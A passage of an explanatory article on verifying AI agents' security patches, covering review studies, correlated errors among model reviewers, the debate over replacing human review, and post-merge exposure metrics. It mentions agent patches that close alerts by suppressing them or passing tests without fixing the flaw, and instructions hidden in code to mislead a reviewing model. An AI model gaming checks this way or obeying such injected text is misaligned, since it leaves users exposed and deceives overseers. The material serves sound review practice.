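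Rabbi and colleagues also ran Semgrep on the code before and after each change. In 104 of the 675 pull requests (15.4%), the change added at least one new finding, and projects merged many of these pull requests anyway. Some of the findings may be false positives, because the researchers counted them without checking each one. Even so, whether a pull request was merged or closed is weak evidence of whether its fix is secure.

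A reviewer should therefore record the security verdict separately from the decision to merge. On the download site, a reviewer might refuse a patch for any of these reasons:

- `../files-old/x` still works, so the patch is insecure;
- the patch blocks the attacks but also refuses `archive.tar.gz`, so it breaks the product;
- the agent also renamed 40 unrelated variables, so the patch goes beyond its scope;
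- the code ignores the project's naming conventions, which is a matter of style;
- the team plans to retire the page next week, so the fix is a low priority.

Only the patch in the first case fails as a security fix, so counting all five as security failures would underrate the agent. The team still needs to keep the alert open in every case, because even a sound patch doesn't remove the vulnerability until someone merges it.

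Merge records are also hard to interpret because many show little sign of review. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests from five agents. Only 5.4% of those by OpenAI's Codex had review records, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. Copilot's pull requests averaged 3.6 human reviews, while those by Codex and Devin typically received one or two quick ones. Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a person to look at them, with a median of 12.6 hours, and were much larger than the others, with a median of 495 changed lines.

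A missing review record doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because the developer who gave the agent its task may have checked the result before merging it. Although Codex's merged changes had less recorded review, projects reverted 6.1% of them within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of changes written by people. But developers mostly revert changes that cause visible problems, and a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years.

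### How a reviewing agent can check a patch

A second model can read every patch, however long the queue. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviRepair*, describe a repair system with two points of review:

1. Three agents investigate the vulnerability separately. One traces how an attacker's input reaches the flaw, one builds an attack that reproduces it, and one works out which inputs the patch must block and which it must still accept.
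2. A reviewing agent checks that the findings describe the same vulnerability, partly by running the attack again. If something is missing or inconsistent, the system sends the work back to the agent responsible.
3. A coordinating agent turns the findings into a validation matrix, a table of test cases with an expected result for each.
4. A patching agent writes a fix and runs every case in the matrix.
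5. Another reviewing agent receives the findings, the completed matrix and the code changes, but not the patching agent's reasoning. It either approves the patch or lists the conditions that the patch fails.

For the download site, the matrix would contain the attacks and the legitimate file names from the previous two sections. It would also include claims that the agents could not confirm, such as whether a visitor's text can reach the preview queue, and mark them as unverified so that a reviewer can see they are still open.

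The first reviewing agent follows two useful rules: "agreement among agents is not evidence", and a claim found only in the original vulnerability report never counts as confirmed. The final reviewer must judge whether the patch repairs the root cause, and may not approve it merely because it passes the matrix, since the system wrote the matrix itself and may have left out the case that matters.

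The design's one obvious weakness is that the patching agent runs the test cases and records the results, so the final reviewer has to rely on that agent's account. A verifier who uses this design should rerun the test cases.

Shi and colleagues compared EviRepair with two general coding agents, running each on the same three language models. The scores below are the share of vulnerabilities whose patches passed hidden tests, averaged over the models.

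| System | PatchEval (230 tasks) | SEC-bench (300 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70.0% | 62.6% |
| OpenCode | 71.9% | 83.3% |
| EviRepair | 79.1% | 93.1% |

On PatchEval, where the agents start from only a written description, EviRepair's largest gains were on authorisation flaws. Repairing these requires knowing exactly which requests the program should allow, and EviRepair works that out before writing any code. Its advantage depended heavily on the model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the strongest of the three models, EviRepair solved only three more PatchEval tasks than OpenCode.

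We also can't tell from these results how much the reviewers contributed. In one experiment with the model GLM-5.2, the researchers replaced all the agents in the patching stage with a single agent, which removed the separate planning, patching and reviewing roles together. The PatchEval score fell from 73.0% to 67.8%. The tests also have the limits described in the previous section, so a patch that passes them may still be wrong.

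### How often model reviewers miss a vulnerability

Yang and colleagues directly tested an agent on the reviewer's task. For each of their 265 cases, they gave the agent the code change, its author's message and the full project, but no hint about the flaw, and asked it to explain what was wrong. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then compared each explanation with the known cause. An explanation did not count as correct if it only named the right file or type of vulnerability.

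The eight models tested found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each finding about three in four, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. All eight models missed the same 23 vulnerabilities.

In 68% of the misses, the agent flagged a file that contained the flaw but explained the flaw wrongly. One change to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program might already have freed. All eight agents flagged the right file, but four said that the program failed to free the memory, which is nearly the opposite problem. An agent that acted on their report might add code to free the memory and leave the dangling pointer in place. A reviewer's warning is a reason to investigate, but the verifier should confirm the explanation before asking for a new patch.

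The models also did worse when the root cause spanned more files, finding about seven in ten of the flaws with one root-cause file but fewer than four in ten of those with five or more. A verifier should therefore trust a model least on the third review question, about other paths.

Software designed for security review gave mixed results. On the cases it completed, Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's detection rate by 7.7 percentage points, at about ten times the cost. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's detection rate by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing.

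Someone reviewing a patch for a known alert has an easier task than these agents had, because the alert already identifies a flaw to look for. But the experiment is a fair test of whether a reviewer would notice a new vulnerability in the patch. It covers only C, C++ and Rust projects. Opus 5.5 was also both one of the models tested and the judge, though this probably made little difference, since a second model agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts. A larger limitation is that Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the agents' other warnings were false.

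An agent may damage a correct patch in response to a false warning. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models frequently judged that correct code failed its requirements.

Models can be poor judges of whether a patch works. The verdicts of Basu and Staron's verifying agents matched the researchers' own in 38% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. With the best of these models, only 19% of the patches were correct, so rejecting every patch would have been right about 81% of the time. The comparison is approximate because the agents could also answer "partially fixed". The numbers are small too. The 69% and 19% figures match 11 and 3 out of 16 cases, and neither is a possible share of 25. The three models were also much less capable than the leaders in Yang and colleagues' test.

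### What makes a second review independent

A second review adds little if the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the patch's author. In an invented example, 100 patches have passed the earlier checks and 30 of them are bad. If a reviewer catches 75% of the bad patches and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, it approves an average of 63 good patches and 7.5 bad ones, so about 11% of the approved patches are bad.

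The benefit of adding another reviewer with the same error rates depends on how much the two reviewers' errors overlap. If their errors are unrelated, the second reviewer approves about 57 of the remaining good patches and 2 of the bad ones, so only 3% of the approved patches are bad. If they make exactly the same errors, the figure stays at 11%.

Using a different model reduces the overlap in missed vulnerabilities but doesn't remove it. If the eight models Yang and colleagues tested had missed vulnerabilities independently, the chance of all eight missing a given one would be the product of their miss rates, or about 0.02%. Over 265 cases, the expected number missed by all eight would be 0.05, but the actual number was 23. Some flaws are harder for every model, so unanimous approval is much weaker evidence than it would be if misses were independent. Still, the eight models combined found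 91.3% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 78.1% for the best single model.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether review by a second model finds more errors, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written the original pieces. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

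The evidence that a fresh session helps is weaker. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), reported that a model finds more errors in its own work when it reviews that work in a separate session. When Song reanalysed the data in October, he left out one set of reviews because he could not confirm that they were genuine model output. The advantage over a single review in the original session was then 1.5 points on a score that combines errors found and false alarms, and was not statistically significant. A fresh session takes almost no extra effort, so it is still sensible, but it shouldn't count as an independent opinion by itself.

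The reviewer should also not see the author's argument at first. Yang and colleagues cite research in which how a change was described biased models' security reviews. Song mentions a pilot in which agents that could see earlier conclusions merely agreed with them. The verifier can give the reviewer the security requirement, the old code, the patch and the raw test results, and hold back the pull request's description. Removing comments the agent added also helps, since they are part of its argument. Once the reviewer has recorded a verdict, it can read the description and check each claim.

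Finally, the reviewer must be able to run the code. In the curl case, an agent that attributed the problem to memory the program failed to free could have tested that explanation with a tool that tracks memory use. Running the code lets the reviewer check an explanation with a test that others can repeat, although none of these studies separately measures how much this improves the review.

### Whether agents should replace human reviewers

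Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should take over most reviews. He points out that developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code, and that agents now write code faster than people can read it. If every change needs a person's approval, the queue grows and reviewers start to approve patches because the code looks plausible and the tests pass. In his view, such a review gives only the appearance of assurance. He would have an independent agent review each change and call in a person when the agent is uncertain or the risk is high.

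The data on human review partly support him. METR's maintainers rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted, and many pull requests from agents show little recorded review. A person who approves a patch after a quick glance may add less than a model that reads the whole project.

Monperrus's evidence that agents are ready is less convincing. He relies partly on SWE-bench, where a patch succeeds if it passes the tests, but METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of such patches. He acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write, and proposes using security-specialised reviewers. However, Yang and colleagues found that specialised tools can also make detection worse. Monperrus also suggests requiring several agents to agree before approval, which should help, but the 23 vulnerabilities that all eight models missed would still get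 through.

He also recognises two problems that better detection would not solve. An attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing model in a comment or other text in the code, and nobody has a complete defence against this. And if an automated approval leads to harm, there may be nobody accountable for the decision.

Basu and Staron reach the opposite conclusion from Monperrus about security work. They recommend continued human review where security is critical, because their agents' patches were uneven in quality. Practitioners who discussed the results with them suggested that a person could pick out the correct statements in a partly correct patch and discard the rest. That would need care, because the result is a new patch that nobody has tested.

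The practical disagreement is narrower than Monperrus's title implies. He would keep human review for high-risk changes, for regulated code in which a named person must take responsibility, and for changes whose correctness depends on requirements the agent has not seen. Many security fixes fall into one of these groups. For example, whether the download site should serve files from `/mnt/archive` depends on what its owner wants, which an agent cannot work out from the code. A routine dependency update is a better candidate for review by an agent alone.

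To settle the rest of the dispute, researchers would need to have people and agents review the same mix of good and bad security patches, then count how often each accepted a bad patch or rejected a good one. None of these studies did that. A team can run a small version of this test on its own past fixes, plus a few deliberately weakened copies.

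## Deciding on a fix and following it after merge

The verifier has to combine the results of the separate checks into one decision. Running every check on every patch would be slow, and each check also rejects some good patches. Which checks to run should depend on how much harm the flaw could do and how hard it is to judge the patch by reading it.

### Which checks to run

| When | Checks |
|---|---|
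| Before the agent starts | Confirm the alert; write down what the server must refuse and what it must keep doing |
| Every patch | Scan the old and new code with the same settings, ignoring suppressions; build it; run the original tests; search for the same mistake elsewhere; replay the PoC if there is one; try a few hidden variants; read the changes |
| Severe flaws, and patches that add a filter | Build a PoC if there is none; fuzz from it; compare old and new behaviour on recorded requests; get a second review |
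| Access-control flaws | All of the above, and test each kind of user against each kind of resource |

Oliveira's advice in his interview with Help Net Security is a reasonable starting point for deciding what counts as severe. He suggests ranking old alerts by evidence of exploitation, by whether an attacker can reach the code in the deployed application, and by how important the system is to the business. He also advises removing duplicates and invalid findings first, so that the alerts don't just turn into a backlog of pull requests. By contrast, a routine dependency upgrade rarely needs more than a scan, a build, the tests and a quick look at the changes.

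Access-control flaws, which let one user do something reserved for another, need more work because the code often doesn't show who should be allowed to do what. Luo and colleagues reviewed repairs that had left a vulnerability exploitable and found that an agent may fix the input handling but not the authorization check that permits access. The agent's own tests can miss this if another check happens to produce the expected refusal.

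Suppose each report on the download site belongs to one customer. A test logs in as Ben and requests Ana's report, which should return a 403. As in the replay script, the test also needs an ordinary request that succeeds, so Ben downloads his own report in the same session. Otherwise, a refusal caused by an expired login could be mistaken for a working ownership check. Testing three users (Ben, a support employee and a visitor who hasn't logged in) on two files (Ana's and Ben's) through two routes (downloads and previews) takes only 12 requests. The owner has to say which of these requests should succeed for the support employee.

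### When to reject, narrow or escalate

The verifier should reject a patch if an attack that breaks the security requirement still works. It should also reject a patch that closes the alert by suppressing it, moving the code out of the scan or deleting a feature that people use. Shen and colleagues do accept one kind of deletion, because removing the second free can be the right fix when a program frees the same memory twice.

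A patch needs narrowing if it stops the attacks but also blocks permitted requests or edits unrelated code. Shen and colleagues saw agents add checks that were broader than the vulnerable condition. The verifier tells the agent which requirement the patch violates, then reruns all of its own checks on the new version, because a narrower patch may allow an attack that the first one blocked.

Some decisions belong to the software's owner or a security specialist, such as whether the site should serve files from `/mnt/archive`, what to do when the replay of a severe flaw stays inconclusive, and which of two reviewers is right about the cause. Repeated failures are another reason to escalate. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), which covers agents' pull requests of all kinds, reports that a merged pull request with ten times as many commits as another in the same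 project had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix.

In an emergency, it may be worth merging a patch that the verifier knows is incomplete. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) describes a file-upload flaw in Chamilo, a learning platform. Its developers first blocked direct access to the upload folders, and 16 days later they released a full fix that filtered out dangerous files. The verifier should record an incomplete patch like the first one as a workaround and keep the finding open. In a public project, an incomplete patch can also show attackers where to look, which makes the full fix more urgent.

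### What to attach to the pull request

The final reviewing agent in the system by Shi and colleagues must mark each required item as passed or as waived with a reason. The items include the root cause, the path from entry point to sink, the restored security boundary, legitimate uses and any gaps in the analysis. People can use the same rule, since a written waiver shows later readers what nobody tested. For the corrected download site, the record might look like this:

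| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Cause | A visitor's text selects a file, and nothing confirms that the file is inside `/srv/files` |
| Requirement | The full sentence that the verifier wrote before the repair |
| Changes | `download` and `make_preview` now both use the corrected `safe_path` |
| Scan | Alert present on the old code and absent on the new, with the scanner's version and settings |
| Attacks | Five worked on the old code, and all five fail on the new |
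| Permitted requests | Four unusual file names work on both versions |
| Waived | Comparison on recorded traffic, because no recording exists |
| Decision | The reviewer's name, verdict and reason |

To keep the hidden attacks hidden, the pull request should give only their number, with a link to a restricted log.

The record includes test results on the old code because a test that passes on the fixed code can also pass on the old code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for slow software and found that the tests accompanying most merged fixes also passed on the unfixed code. Nine of 30 merged fixes brought no significant speed-up or made the program slower. The rates for security fixes may differ.

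### Why independence matters more than the number of checks

To illustrate the combined effect of the checks with hypothetical numbers, suppose 1,000 patches closed their alerts but 300 of them did not remove the vulnerability. Replaying the exploit catches 60% of these bad patches, variant tests catch half of the rest, and review catches half of those that remain. Each check also wrongly rejects 5% of the good patches that reach it.

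The table compares two extremes, one where the checks err independently and one where the variant tests and the review miss exactly the bad patches that the replay missed.

| After | Good patches left | Bad patches left (independent) | Bad share | Bad patches left (same misses) | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert check | 700 | 300 | 30% | 300 | 30% |
| Replay | 665 | 120 | 15% | 120 | 15% |
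| Variant tests | 632 | 60 | 9% | 120 | 16% |
| Review | 600 | 30 | 5% | 120 | 17% |

With independent errors, the verifier accepts 630 patches, of which 30 are bad. With shared misses, it accepts 720, of which 120 are bad. In the shared case, the last two checks raise the bad share of accepted patches from 15% to 17%, because they reject 65 good patches and no bad ones. With ten checks that all missed the same patches, the share would be 22%, compared with 9% for two checks with independent errors.

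Even in the good case, 100 of the 370 rejected patches are sound, so each rejection should include a specific reason that somebody can dispute.

Real checks fall between these extremes, and a team can estimate where by testing them on known bad patches that pass the replay, such as deliberately weakened copies of past fixes. If the team has 40 such patches, and the variant tests and the reviewer each miss 20, about 10 would get past both if their errors were independent. If 18 actually get past both, that rate of 45% implies that 54 of the 120 bad patches in the example would be accepted, making up about 8% of all accepted patches. With only 40 test patches, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from roughly 6% to 11%.

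Language models used as judges overlap considerably. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten of them and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. They estimate that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for *n* judges with average correlation *ρ* gives the same result:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

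This never exceeds 1/*ρ*, about 4.8 here, however large *n* becomes. These judges were not reviewing security patches, so the exact numbers may not apply to patch review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Upgrading both the patching and reviewing agents may therefore make each one better while making their mistakes more alike.

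Checks that use different evidence are less likely to make the same mistakes. A replay shows what one attack does, a comparison on recorded traffic shows what ordinary customers get, and a reviewer who reads the whole project may notice the preview queue. But all the checks depend on the written requirement, so someone other than its author should read it before the work begins.

### What to record after merge

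Some bad patches will get through, so the team should give each fix an identifier and link later events to it.

| Event | What it may reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The alert reopens | Someone undid the fix, or the scanner's rules improved | Flaws that the rules never covered |
| Someone reverts the fix | The patch broke something visible | Vulnerabilities that nobody has noticed |
| A follow-up fix | The patch was incomplete or caused a new bug | Corrections that nobody linked to the original |
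| A new report of the same flaw | Another way in | Gaps that nobody has found yet |

There seems to be no published revert rate for agent-written security fixes. AppSec Santa looked for one in August 2026 and asked readers to send any they knew of. The closest evidence covers all kinds of changes made by agents.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 4,505 merged pull requests from five agents for 30 days each. A later fix touched one of the same files in 22.9% of cases. When the researchers checked whether the later fix corrected the earlier change, the figure fell to 4.5%, so a team that counts every later fix to the same file could overstate its failures about fivefold. Half of the follow-up fixes within the 30 days came in the first week. In the same projects and period, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10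 to 2.39). The same agent opened the follow-up fix in about 70% of cases. A security team should run the full set of checks again on such a fix.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects up to May 2026. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by people. For security fixes alone, the estimated rate was 20% higher for agents' lines, but the confidence interval ran from 18% lower to 75% higher, and the estimate for reverts was even less certain. Projects that merged more pull requests without review tended to spend more effort maintaining agents' code relative to people's code, but this correlation may reflect other differences between the projects.

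Revert rates and follow-up fix rates can rank agents differently, so either measure alone can mislead. Kraishan found that Codex had the lowest 90-day revert rate of five agents, at 6.1%, and Devin the highest, at 14.5%. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, using the same public collection, found that Codex had the highest rate of follow-up fixes, at 5.5%, compared with 3.7% for Devin. Developers may have been more likely to fix Codex's mistakes and revert Devin's, or the agents may have had different tasks. Kraishan also identified reverts by searching commit messages, which misses cases where a developer rewrites the code without mentioning a revert.

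Security failures can take much longer to appear. Qi and colleagues looked at 25,113 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities with open-source patches, dating from 1999 to 2025. In 641 cases (2.6%) the first patch was incomplete, and in 119 (0.5%) a patch introduced a bug. These are probably undercounts, because the researchers included only patches listed under the same CVE number, and a later bypass often gets its own. For example, PraisonAI, a framework for building AI agents, fixed CVE-2026-40287, but the bypass of that fix became CVE-2026-44334, so anyone who followed only the first number would have recorded a success. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) reproduced the incomplete fix by replaying the original trigger and then testing a second path.

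Iranmanesh and colleagues found gaps in official fixes. Projects later closed some of them, after a median delay of just over two years, but nine were still open between one and a half and ten years after the original fix. A clean record at 90 days is therefore weak evidence that a security fix is complete. Separate results at 30 days, one year and two years are more useful, with each leaving out fixes that haven't yet reached that age. The team can also keep running its hidden attacks on each release to catch later edits that remove the protection.

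### How faster closure can leave exposure unchanged

Exposure is the amount of serious, reachable vulnerability in the software people are running. One way to measure it is to add up the days each serious vulnerability was present in the live product. A hundred vulnerabilities present for a whole 90-day quarter amount to 9,000 vulnerability-days.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company starts each of two quarters with 100 serious vulnerabilities, all flagged by the scanner.

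| | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts closed | 60 | 240 |
| Average time to closure | 30 days | 3 days |
| Serious vulnerabilities removed | 20 | 20 |
| Serious vulnerabilities introduced | 20 | 20 |
| Serious vulnerabilities left | 100 | 100 |

The agent closes four times as many alerts, ten times faster, but the product is no safer. Of the 240 alerts it closes, 130 are false positives, 80 are minor problems and 30 are serious vulnerabilities, ten of which it doesn't fix. If the scanner also flags the 20 new vulnerabilities, the dashboard shows 90 serious alerts while 100 vulnerabilities remain.

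The average time to closure is misleading because it leaves out alerts that are still open, so the hardest vulnerabilities don't affect it. It also counts a false closure on the third day as three days, although the vulnerability may remain for years. If a bypass turns up six months after a fix, the team should add those six months to its exposure record instead of counting exposure from the day of the report.

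GitHub (2025) added "time to remediate" for alerts in pull requests to its dashboard, with an example showing 15.6 hours with autofix and 17.4 hours without. These figures measure how quickly alerts close. Changes in how a metric is defined can also affect its trend. In December 2025, for example, GitHub recalculated past counts of alerts fixed with autofix.

Exposure counts only the vulnerabilities a team knows about, so a better scanner will make it appear to rise. Oliveira advises keeping the scanner's coverage and scope consistent. If the rules must change, the team can scan an old release with the new rules to see how much of the increase comes from better detection.

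### What deployed programmes publish

Oliveira told Help Net Security in November 2026 that, to judge whether software is becoming safer, he would rather look at high-risk exposure over time than at mean time to remediation, and would also check whether fewer vulnerabilities are introduced or reach production. For GitHub's own product, though, he reported speed and time savings. He said that customers fixed their security backlog at four times the rate of "human-only baselines", and that autofix saved developers more than 1.5 million hours of security review in 2025. The first figure comes from the earlier version of autofix, which only made suggestions. He didn't explain how GitHub chose the baselines or whether a closed alert was enough to count as fixed, so we can't infer from the first figure how many vulnerabilities the agent removes.

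Google has described its process for Chrome in more detail. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), published on 30 July, a repair goes through these steps:

1. A fixing agent receives the context of the bug and writes several candidate fixes.
2. A critic agent chooses the best one and prepares material to help developers evaluate it.
3. The two agents revise the code in a loop modelled on code review, checking that it works and follows the project's style.
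4. Test-writing agents add tests for the platforms that Chrome supports.
5. A developer reviews the fix.
6. Severe fixes go straight into the current release branch, which Google monitors for crashes and regressions.

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. Language models now write candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities, but Google doesn't say how many of the 1,072 fixes began that way. It also doesn't say whether the critic attacks the patched program, how often the critic or a developer rejects a fix, or how many fixes caused a regression. The Chrome 152 release notes list 327 security fixes but give no regression rate either (Google, 2026). The missing figures aren't evidence that the fixes were bad.

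Google's account shows why exposure doesn't end when a project merges a fix. Chrome's code is public, so an attacker can study a fix before users receive it, and an ordinary change takes weeks to reach them. Google says that triage, repair, testing and release take one to two days for a security bug, and that waiting for users to restart the browser can then be a significant part of the remaining risk. It is testing two security releases a week and developing a way to update most of Chrome without a restart. For software that other projects include, exposure should be measured until those projects adopt the new version, as the security consultancy SRLabs also says.

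Public security advisories give a wider view of how often agents take part in repairs. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) searched the commits cited in 35,774 GitHub-reviewed advisories for signs of an agent, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author. After removing 29 that had matched only because a human contributor was called Devin, it found 469 advisories. In 448 of them, the commit credited an agent directly. In the other 21, it only added configuration or instructions for an agent, which doesn't show that an agent wrote the fix.

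Agents appeared in 1.0% of the advisories published in 2025 and in 6.4% to 9.9% of those published each month from July to September 2026. The true share could be higher, because many projects discard co-author lines when they merge. About half of the 469 advisories involving agents were of high or critical severity, similar to other advisories from the same months. Path traversal was more common than in those other advisories (10.7% compared with 7.4%), as was missing authentication (4.1% compared with 1.8%). Agents are therefore already involved in the kinds of repairs that need the most careful checking.

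Segal and colleagues measured how long GitHub took to review each advisory, not whether the fixes were correct. They found that review was no quicker when an agent had been involved. For advisories that projects publish on GitHub themselves, the median wait for review rose from 0.4 days in January 2026 to 41.4 days in September. GitHub's dependency alerts rely on reviewed advisories, so a project can have no open alerts while a published vulnerability in one of its packages still awaits review.
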